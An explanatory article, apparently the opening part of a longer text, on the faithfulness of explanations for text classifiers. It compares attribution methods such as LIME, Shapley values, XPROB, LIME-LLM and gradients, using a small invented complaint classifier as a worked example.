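# Faithfulness of Explanations for Text Classifiers

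## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that route customer emails, flag hate speech or mark a film review as favourable. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and people cannot tell why a particular email went to the spam folder by inspecting the network's millions of internal numbers. Researchers have developed methods for explaining these decisions. An explanation is faithful if it gives an accurate account of what the classifier relied on. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and readers usually cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful.

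Faithfulness matters most when somebody will act on the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the spurious feature that caused an error. An unfaithful explanation misleads both of them. Faithfulness can also matter legally. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues read the regulation as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision, even when a machine-learning model made it.

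### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A classifier receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for a category, often a probability. If the score reaches a threshold, the classifier assigns the text to the category. With more than two categories, it usually computes a score for each and picks the highest. An explanation concerns one of these scores, normally the chosen category's. Anyone who tests the explanation by altering the text has to measure that same score, even if another category now scores highest.

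An invented classifier sorts messages to a shop into "complaint" and "not a complaint". It gives a message a complaint score of 0.9 if the message contains "refund" or "broken" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. The threshold is 0.5. The message to explain is "refund broken kettle".

| Message | Complaint score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| refund broken kettle | 0.9 | complaint |
| refund broken | 0.9 | complaint |
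| refund kettle | 0.9 | complaint |
| broken kettle | 0.9 | complaint |
| kettle | 0.1 | not a complaint |

A rule that fits in one sentence doesn't need an explanation method, but it is useful here because anyone can check whether an explanation matches it. This check isn't possible with a large neural network.

### The forms an explanation can take

An attribution gives each token a number for its importance to the score. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat-map, with darker shading on the more important tokens. One possible attribution for the kettle message is 0.4 for "refund", 0.4 for "broken" and 0 for "kettle". These numbers add up to 0.8, the difference between the score of this message and the score of a message with neither word. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat attribution as a narrow problem within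 explanation that involves dividing one prediction among the parts of one input, with each way of dividing it carrying its own assumptions.

A rationale is a subset of the tokens, without weights. For the kettle message, it might be "refund" and "broken" together, or "refund" alone. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few tokens with the highest scores, but this can lose information. In the attribution above, two words tie for the highest score, so a rationale that keeps only the top token leaves out a word that scored just as high.

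A counterfactual explanation is a change to the text that would have changed the category. Deleting only "refund" or only "broken" from the kettle message does not change the category, but deleting both words lowers the score to 0.1, which is below the threshold. Deleting both words is therefore the counterfactual explanation.

The last form is a written reason, a sentence or two of ordinary language such as "the customer wants money back for a faulty product". It need not use any words from the text, which makes it easy to read but hard to test. As Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a tester cannot simply delete a free-form explanation from the input and see what happens to the prediction.

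Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024), a survey of explanations for text classifiers, uses "rationale" for both selected tokens and written reasons, calling the first extractive and the second abstractive. Other authors call selected tokens "highlights". Some use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, while others reserve it for the rate at which a simpler stand-in model reproduces the classifier's outputs.

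Explanations also differ in how much they cover and how they are produced. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the one about the kettle message, while a global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour on all texts. The one-sentence rule is a complete global explanation of the invented classifier. A post-hoc method takes a trained classifier and does extra work to explain it, for instance by running it on altered texts. A self-explaining classifier produces its explanation as it decides. A decision tree does this, since the path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation.

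In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) sorted 50 papers along these two lines. They found that 46 concerned local explanations, and counted 35 of those 46 as self-explaining. But many of the 35 present attention weights as the explanation. Attention weights are the numbers a neural network uses to mix information from different tokens. They do emerge from the computation, but it does not follow that the tokens with large weights decided the outcome. More generally, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a model like any other, and that such a model should face the same tests as a post-hoc method.

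### Checking explanations against the rule

Suppose someone explains the kettle decision with the sentence "the customer mentions a kettle". The sentence is true of the message, but it is an unfaithful explanation because the word "kettle" played no part in the decision. The score stays at 0.9 when "kettle" is deleted or replaced with "toaster", and a message consisting of "kettle" alone scores 0.1.

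Now suppose the explanation is "refund". This is better, but how much better depends on how the reader interprets it. It is correct if it means that "refund" was enough for the decision, since "refund kettle" also scores 0.9, but wrong if it means that the decision depended on "refund", since "broken kettle" scores 0.9 too. The explanation is partial because it names a word the classifier responds to but omits that "broken" would have been enough without it. Researchers measure these two readings as sufficiency, which is how far the score falls when only the named tokens are kept, and comprehensiveness, which is how far it falls when only those tokens are removed.

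The full explanation for this message is that either word alone was enough for the classifier to label it a complaint, so neither was necessary. A customer who wanted to reword the message to avoid that label would need the full explanation. If they were told only about "refund", they would remove that word and the message would still be labelled a complaint.

### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

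The written reason above, that the customer wants money back for a faulty product, would satisfy almost any reader. But it implies that the classifier understands what the customer wants, when it only tests for two words. The message "no refund needed, lovely kettle" would score 0.9 because it contains "refund", even though the customer doesn't want money back. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that people who see an explanation tend to attribute something like beliefs and goals to the model. Someone who notices that a translation system always renders "doctor" as male may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

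Researchers often score explanations by comparing them with words that human annotators have marked. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, use several data sets, including one of film reviews. Its annotators received each review with its correct label, positive or negative, and marked the parts that supported the label. Their marks cannot contain information about what any classifier did, because the task did not involve one. Brandl and Eberle therefore use agreement with these marks to measure plausibility, and they test faithfulness separately by intervening on the tokens. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, also treat overlap with human rationales as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

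An explanation can match human judgment and still be unfaithful, as the kettle message shows. Annotators asked to justify the label "complaint" would surely mark "refund" and "broken", which happen to be the words the classifier defined above relies on. Suppose a second classifier, trained on messages from a month when the shop sold a batch of defective kettles, gives 0.9 to any message containing "kettle" and 0.1 to all others. It gives our message the same score. An explanation consisting of "refund" and "broken" would still match the annotators' marks perfectly, but it would be entirely false, because the second classifier's score depends only on "kettle".

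Another problem is that annotators disagree with each other. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words behind their choice. Agreement on the marked words was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So there is often no single human rationale for an explanation to match, even though the classifier's behaviour on a post is a fact that does not depend on people's opinions of the post.

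Muscato and colleagues also report both kinds of measurement for ten ways of training a classifier on these posts. The version whose rationales overlapped most with the human ones, at 0.557, had a comprehensiveness of 0.380. The version with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.479, had an overlap of only 0.141. This is only suggestive, because the comparison is between different classifiers and the sufficiency scores favoured the first version. Still, choosing by overlap alone would have ruled out the version whose rationales had the most effect on its own score.

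A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should therefore look bad. The standard example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a widely used post-hoc method. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. When they explained one of its decisions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The training data support the explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The classifier had learned a shortcut that would fail on text from other sources. Annotators would have marked none of the header words, so a method that highlighted "God" and "church" instead would have scored far better with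 them, but it would have hidden the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue from these considerations that measures of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue against using correct labels, since a method ought to explain wrong decisions as well as right ones. Brandl and Eberle break this second rule on two of their three tasks, where they ask a model for its rationale only when it has classified the text correctly. This keeps the comparison with human annotators clean but leaves out the errors, which a developer most wants explained.

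Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight was unfaithful. The case is deliberately extreme, but a weaker correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would also improve users' results. To show what is at stake, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than an obviously nonsensical one.

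### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, researchers need another way to assess it. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests that researchers had been using and found that they relied on three assumptions, which were seldom stated. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions but do not endorse them.

The first, which they call the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such models differently cannot be faithful, and critics can refute a method by building a second model that makes the same predictions as the first but gets a different explanation. A simple stand-in model is also unfaithful if its decisions differ from the classifier's. For example, the rule "complaint if the message contains refund" is unfaithful because it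 doesn't label "broken kettle" a complaint, as the classifier does.

Writing the kettle classifier as a program shows the weakness of the model assumption. One program might look for "refund" first and stop as soon as it finds the word, while another might look for "broken" first. The two programs give the same output for every possible message, so under the model assumption they must get the same explanation. But on "refund broken kettle" the first stops at "refund" and never checks for "broken", and the second does the reverse. Someone who wants to know which steps the machine carried out will say that the explanations should differ. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process", whereas Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour on a particular input, and in this case the two definitions lead to different conclusions. The kettle classifier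 as defined above is only a relation between messages and scores, so an explanation of it can only be about behaviour.

The prediction assumption extends the idea from similar models to similar texts: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives very different explanations for "refund broken kettle" and "refund broken toaster" would rightly fail this test. But "refund kettle" and "broken kettle" also differ by a single word and also share a score of 0.9, and their correct explanations have no word in common. The test therefore depends on which texts count as similar. Every pixel in an image can be changed by an amount too small to see, but a word can't be changed so slightly, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that this makes such tests hard to apply to language.

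The third, the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Heat-maps depend on this assumption because a single number per token cannot represent an effect that the token has only in combination with another. Tests that erase the highest-ranked tokens and measure the change in the score also depend on it.

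The kettle message breaks this assumption at "refund" and "broken". Deleting "refund" lowers the score by 0, and deleting "broken" lowers it by 0. If the contributions were independent, deleting both would lower it by 0 + 0 = 0, and in fact it falls by 0.8. Starting from the other end is no better. Adding "refund" to "kettle" raises the score by 0.8, and so does adding "broken", so adding both ought to raise it by 1.6, to an impossible 1.7. No choice of one number per word gives the right score in all four cases. The formula that does has a term for the pair. Writing r = 1 if "refund" is present and 0 if not, and b likewise for "broken", it is

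score = 0.1 + 0.8r + 0.8b − 0.8rb.

The last term subtracts the effect the second word would have had if the first had not already produced it. An attribution of 0.4 to each word splits this term evenly between them. That is a reasonable convention, but a reader who sees two equal scores will probably think that each word supplied half of the effect and that removing one would halve it. For this reason, some methods score pairs of tokens. Sun describes explanations that replace the single list of scores with a table containing one score for each pair.

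### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Once the assumptions are explicit, it is easy to find a case that violates one of them, and Jacovi and Goldberg saw many such cases in the literature. One researcher would propose a method, and another would construct an input or a twin model on which it failed and conclude that the method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because the conclusion is certain in advance. An explanation short enough to read only approximates the process it explains, so it loses information that will matter for some input. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly conceded four years earlier that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

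They ask instead for a way to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree of faithfulness might vary by model and task, so that a method does well on film reviews and badly on question answering. It might also vary across texts, so that one can rely on the explanation of a particular decision but not of every decision. They leave it to the field to supply a formula. Later work has adopted this graded view, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which treats the result of a faithfulness check as a matter of degree.

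*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes grading an explanation's faithfulness by how much more often an observer correctly predicts what the model does with similar texts when given the explanation than without it. For the kettle message, this measure ranks three possible explanations in the order one would want. Deleting words from the message can produce seven other texts, counting the empty one. An observer who takes "kettle" to be the whole basis of the decision predicts three of the seven categories correctly. With "refund" the observer predicts five, and with "refund or broken" all seven.

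The distances are less reassuring. An observer with no explanation, who knows only that the original message was a complaint and guesses "complaint" every time, also gets five right, so by this measure "refund" adds nothing. If the test uses only the three texts with a single word missing, "kettle" and "refund" tie at two out of three. The classifier and the explanations are the same in both tests, so only the choice of related texts changed the grades. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the requirement of faithfulness alone does not settle such choices.

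## Altering the text and fitting a simple model: LIME and Shapley values

Deleting words from "refund broken kettle" can produce only eight texts, counting the original and the empty one, so we can run the invented classifier on all of them. A message with 30 different words has about a billion such texts. LIME and methods based on Shapley values run the classifier on a sample of these texts and summarize the results as one number per word. They need only the classifier's scores, so they work even when a company keeps the classifier's inner workings private. Most of their errors come from the choice of altered texts or from describing the classifier with a single number per word.

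### How LIME works

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does:

1. Choose at random how many of the text's distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then choose which ones. Delete every occurrence of each chosen word.
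2. Run the classifier on what is left and record the score.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Give each altered text a weight, which is lower the more words it has lost.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, and report its largest coefficients.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered texts z. Here f(z) is the classifier's score and π(z) is the weight. The linear model's prediction, g(z), is an intercept plus the coefficient of each word still present. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated models. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model that uses more than K words, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they pick the words with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit those words by least squares.

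The weight depends only on the fraction t of distinct words that the text has lost:

π = exp[−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²].

The bandwidth ν sets the width of the neighbourhood. At the default of 0.25, a text missing a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87, one missing half has 0.50, and the empty text has 0.0003.

The kettle message has only eight variants, so the method doesn't need to sample. The simplest version uses all eight texts with equal weights, which makes each word's coefficient the average score of the texts with the word minus the average score of those without it. The four texts with "refund" average 0.9 and the four without it average 0.5, so "refund" gets 0.4. "Broken" also gets 0.4, "kettle" gets 0, and the intercept is 0.3. This linear model predicts 1.1 when both "refund" and "broken" are present, 0.7 when one is, and 0.3 when neither is. The classifier gives 0.9, 0.9 and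 0.1, so the linear model is off by 0.2 on every text.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Applied to a text, the method starts with no words, adds them back one at a time in a random order, and records how much the score changes with each word. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In half of the six orders of the kettle message, "refund" is added before "broken" and raises the score by 0.8. In the other half, it is added after "broken" and changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.4. "Broken" also gets 0.4, by the same calculation. "Kettle" gets 0 because it never changes the score.

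As a formula, the Shapley value of word i in a text of d words is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those words are present. The factorials give the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

Shapley values are appealing because they are the only ones with four properties, which Sarpong and Commey list as axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between the score of the full text and that of the empty one. Symmetry gives equal values to words that have the same effect in every combination, and the dummy axiom gives 0 to a word that never has an effect. Additivity says that if one classifier's score is the sum of two others', each word's value for that classifier is the sum of its values for the other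 two. The first three axioms are enough to determine the values in the kettle message, where "kettle" gets 0 and the other two words get 0.4 each.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a similar result for all explanations that add up one number per word, including LIME. They require such an explanation to reproduce the classifier's score on the original text and to assign zero to absent words. They also require consistency, meaning that if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of words, the word's value must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. The equal-weights model above fails the first because it predicts 1.1 for a message that scores 0.9.

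An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, estimates the values by regression. It follows LIME's recipe but drops the penalty and gives a text with k of its d words left the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. LIME's weights fall steadily as words disappear, whereas these are as high for a text with one word left as for a text with one word missing. For the full text and the empty text the formula gives infinity, so the linear model has to match both exactly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly treats KernelSHAP as one case of fitting a linear model locally, with its own definition of the neighbourhood.

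On the kettle message, KernelSHAP sets the intercept to 0.1, requires the coefficients to sum to 0.8, and weights the other six texts equally. The coefficients are again 0.4, 0.4 and 0. This linear model is right when both or neither of the two words are present, but it predicts 0.5 instead of 0.9 when only one is. Two surrogates can therefore have the same word scores but be wrong about different texts.

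A method that needs less computation is to remove one word at a time and see how far the score falls. As the previous section showed, this gives 0 for every word in the kettle message, which leaves the whole 0.8 unexplained. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem with decision trees, where changing one feature often had no effect on the prediction. Shapley values avoid this problem because they also measure a word's effect when other words are missing.

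### Sampling noise and the cost of reducing it

On a text of ordinary length, LIME samples only a tiny share of the possible altered texts, so two runs can give different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their guarantee is of little practical use because the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e raised to 10/ν², where ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. In practice, far fewer samples can be enough. When they ran LIME 100 times with the default 5,000 samples on restaurant reviews of 29 and 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the values their theory predicts. Those tests used a linear model and a small decision tree, and the match may be worse for a large neural network.

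Shapley estimates are noisy too. The obvious way to approximate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this method with estimating the values by regression. It tested both on two decision trees, one using ten features and one using three out of 100, and regression was much more accurate for the same number of model runs.

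Running a large classifier thousands of times for each explanation takes a lot of computation. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) avoid this by training a small network to predict the scores that LIME or SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's name for their Shapley-based methods) would give. The network takes the classifier's internal representations of each word and of the whole sentence, and learns from about 400 sentences per category that LIME or SHAP has already explained. Preparing the network takes seven to nine hours per task. It can then explain a short sentence in about half a second, compared with 5.7 seconds for LIME or SHAP using only 256 altered texts.

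PLEX's main reported result is 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP across four tasks, including emotion and fake-news classification. Agreement is weaker for the highest-ranked words. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but their top two words overlapped by only 55% and their top three by about 50%. Removing PLEX's top words reduced the classifier's accuracy about as much as removing LIME's, so some of the disagreements may be between words of similar importance. However, even a perfect copy of LIME would reproduce LIME's mistakes, and PLEX cannot detect them because it never runs the classifier on an altered version of the text it is explaining.

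### The width of the neighbourhood

More samples do not help if the neighbourhood is wrong. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth ν, and they show a review in which the word "came" has a negative coefficient when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when ν is above 0.2. In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis, Garreau and Luxburg (2020) also found that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

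Mardaoui and Garreau's formula also gives the scores that LIME would report for the kettle message with unlimited samples. At the default bandwidth, they are 0.33 for "refund", 0.33 for "broken" and 0.14 for "kettle". With a very wide neighbourhood, they are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.13. In both cases, LIME gives a positive score to "kettle", which the classifier ignores. When all eight texts count equally, each text with "kettle" is matched by the same text without it, and the linear model's errors cancel out. LIME's sampling upsets this balance. For example, it always deletes at least one word, so the sample includes "refund broken" but not the matching text with "kettle", which is the original message.

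Three words is an extreme case, and the analysis is more favourable to LIME for longer texts. One of the test classifiers returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives all three words clearly positive coefficients and every other word a coefficient near zero. For a linear classifier, each word's coefficient is roughly 1.36 times its true contribution, so LIME ranks the words correctly. The linear result assumes a very wide neighbourhood, but experiments at the default setting matched it well. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model, so the favourable results extend to combinations of simple models such as random forests.

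### Interactions between words

In the "food" example, "food" is enough by itself, while "about" and "everything" only work together. A reader can't tell this from three positive coefficients.

The problem is plainer in a variant of the kettle classifier that gives 0.9 only to messages containing both "refund" and "broken", and 0.1 to all others. It still gives "refund broken kettle" 0.9, but deleting either "refund" or "broken" now changes the category. The table gives the scores for "refund", "broken" and "kettle", in that order.

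| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, equal weights | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| LIME, default settings, unlimited samples | 0.33, 0.33, 0.14 | 0.47, 0.47, −0.14 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |

Shapley values are identical for the two classifiers, although a customer would have to do different things in each case to avoid the complaint label. LIME's numbers differ, but only because of the same imbalance that gave "kettle" a score, and no reader could infer the rule from them. Removing one word at a time looked useless for the first classifier, but it clearly distinguishes the two.

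Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered texts and showing the result to the user. Here, the equal-weights model has an R² of 0.67, meaning that it accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the scores, so the user would know that it misses something. The user couldn't learn this from the number of texts the surrogate categorizes correctly, because it puts all eight on the right side of the 0.5 threshold. Neither figure would show which of the two rules the classifier follows, since each is the same for both classifiers.

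### Broken sentences and the meaning of a missing word

LIME deletes a little over half of a text's distinct words on average, so many of the inputs it gives the classifier are fragments that barely read as language. A neural network trained on ordinary sentences may respond to these fragments very differently from real messages. If so, a surrogate can fit the classifier's scores on the fragments well and still describe behaviour that users won't encounter. The same objection applies to faithfulness tests that remove words.

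Shapley values raise the same problem in a different form, because someone has to define v(S) when words are missing. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in the method. One option is to delete the missing words. Another, closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition, is to average the classifier's score over realistic texts that contain the remaining words. The two options agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

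Using realistic texts can give a positive Shapley value to a word the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier ignores "kettle", but customers mostly mention kettles when one has broken. Realistic messages containing "kettle" will then often contain "broken" too, so learning that "kettle" is present raises the expected score, and the second definition gives "kettle" a positive value. Whether that is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. If they want to know which words the classifier responds to, deletion gives the better answer here.

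### Neighbourhoods of fluent text

Several researchers have kept LIME's linear model and replaced its fragments with proper sentences. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) uses an autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and back again. The method finds real texts whose numbers are close to the original's but which the classifier puts in the other category. It then takes points at small steps between those texts and the original, turns them back into sentences, and fits a linear model to the sentences closest to the original.

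Words that appear only in the new sentences can be informative. A random forest classified the review "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed this to "worth", which suggests that the classifier had missed the negation. XPROAX also gave a strong negative score to "not", which was not in the review, and replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the decision. The classifier could handle "not" but not "n't", and deleting words from the review would not have shown this.

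Cai and colleagues tested the method on short Yelp and Amazon reviews, with a random forest and a neural network. They deleted the words that each explanation marked as supporting the decision, inserted the words it marked as opposing it, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. For the neural network on Yelp, the fall was 0.825 with XPROAX and 0.564 with LIME. For a baseline that deleted random words and inserted a strongly worded opposite, the fall was 0.136.

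This tests the classifier's behaviour, so it is more relevant to faithfulness than agreement with annotators is. But it favours XPROAX, which can insert words from outside the review in well-chosen places. LIME supplies no outside words, and anything it inserts is placed at random. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the advantage but point out that XSPELLS, an earlier autoencoder method that also supplies outside words, scored only 0.084, so having such words is not enough. That is fair, but it does not show how much of XPROAX's lead over LIME comes from a better account of the words in the review. LIME scored slightly higher per word changed in this setting, at 0.348 against 0.302, although XPROAX led in the other three settings.

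They also argue that XPROAX is more stable, citing a few short phrases. For "horrible food", which the network confidently called negative, XPROAX gave "horrible" a score of 0.45 and LIME gave it 0.04. They attribute LIME's result to the small number of texts it can make from two words. Another explanation fits the numbers equally well. In "great food", LIME scored "food" as evidence against a positive verdict, so the network may well call "food" negative by itself. Deleting "horrible" would then change almost nothing, and 0.04 would accurately reflect the classifier's strange behavior.

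An autoencoder is itself a network that nobody can inspect, so XPROAX explains one black box with the help of another. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, replace it with word counts. Their method, XPROB, starts from real reviews in the opposite category and inserts words from the original one by one, each in the place where it most often appears next to its new neighbours in a collection of 20,000 reviews. These are the results for BERT, a widely used language network, on Yelp:

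| Method | R² of surrogate | Agreement on category | Fall in confidence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.514 | 0.882 | 0.366 | 0.15 |
| XPROAX | 0.858 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 8.87 |
| XPROB | 0.777 | 0.943 | 0.760 | 1.02 |

XPROB nearly matches XPROAX in about a ninth of the time. Cai and colleagues note that the fall in confidence again includes inserted words. The R² figures are hard to compare because each surrogate imitates the classifier on its own set of altered texts, and a set that changes smoothly from one category to the other is easier to fit with a straight line. A higher R² may therefore not mean a more faithful explanation of the original decision.

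The 2024 paper also includes a larger stability test, on 200 groups of near-identical restaurant comments. XPROAX's scores for the same adjective varied more than LIME's, with an average deviation of 0.148 compared with 0.109, which weakens the earlier claim. XPROB's scores varied less than either, with an average deviation of 0.082.

### LIME-LLM and agreement with annotators

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) uses a large language model to rewrite the text. The method fixes some of the words and asks the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to fill the gaps so that the result reads naturally. It tells the model to keep the predicted category in half of the 20 altered texts and to push the other half towards a different category. It then fits a linear model that relates the classifier's scores to which of the original words remain. Because the fixed words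 don't change, it is easier to tell which change had which effect than with the free paraphrasing used by an earlier method, LLiMe.

The evaluation covers 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), HateXplain (the hate-speech collection described earlier) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a word annotators marked scores higher than a word they left unmarked. Random scores would give 0.5.

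| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These are gains in plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues call them gains in "explanation fidelity". The scores measure how well explanations match the words people marked, and only on texts that the classifier got right. A method that ignored the classifier and guessed which words people would mark could get the best score in this table.

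In LIME-LLM, the classifier scores every altered text, but the alterations also depend on which words the language model associates with negative reviews. When Mihaila and colleagues ask the language model to change a text's category, they deliberately place the gaps at words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. The second classifier from the previous section responds only to "kettle". If the gaps fall mostly on "refund" and "broken", 20 texts may contain too few changes to "kettle" to reveal this rule.

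Another problem with the comparison with LIME is that two of LIME's three results are far below chance, so it ranked the marked words systematically lower than the rest. Reversing its rankings would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both better than LIME-LLM. Mihaila and colleagues blame broken text, but meaningless fragments should produce noise and a result near 0.5, and Partition SHAP, which also deletes words, scores above 0.5 on all three datasets. One possible cause is a mix-up over signs or categories. The settings may also have contributed, since Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with a kernel width of 0.75, while Mardaoui and Garreau give the software's default for text as 25. The reported 135% improvement on CoLA is relative to LIME's odd score of 0.255, and the improvement over Partition SHAP is about 10%.

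Changing the language model also changes the explanations. When GPT-4.1 filled the gaps instead of Claude, agreement with annotators fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.627 to 0.550 on HateXplain, even though the classifiers and texts were the same.

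## Reading the network from inside: gradients and attention

LIME and Shapley methods need only the classifier's scores. Someone with access to the network can instead inspect its calculations. Explanations of this kind can use gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change in each token, or the attention weights mentioned earlier.

### From a gradient to one number per word

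A neural network first converts the word "refund" into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The gradient of the score with respect to that embedding is another list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if the matching number in the embedding increased slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the tokens.

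A heat-map needs one number per token, so the entries of each token's gradient have to be combined. One option is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against the category. The mean of the entries has a sign, but positive and negative entries can cancel. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.3) and the embedding is (1, −1), the norm is 0.42, the mean is 0, and gradient times input is 0.6.

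Gradient times input estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a neural network.

### Saturation

The kettle classifier has no gradients as it stands, because a word is either present or absent. The formula given earlier for its score has a smooth version, in which a, for "refund", and b, for "broken", can take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

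s = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab).

The gradients are

∂s/∂a = 0.8(1 − b) and ∂s/∂b = 0.8(1 − a).

In "refund broken kettle", a = b = 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. "Kettle" also gets 0 because it isn't in the formula. The explanation therefore doesn't distinguish the two words behind the complaint label from the word the classifier ignores.

This problem, called saturation, occurs when the score has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it. It can also occur outside invented examples. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) notes that gradients may get close to zero in a well-fitted model.

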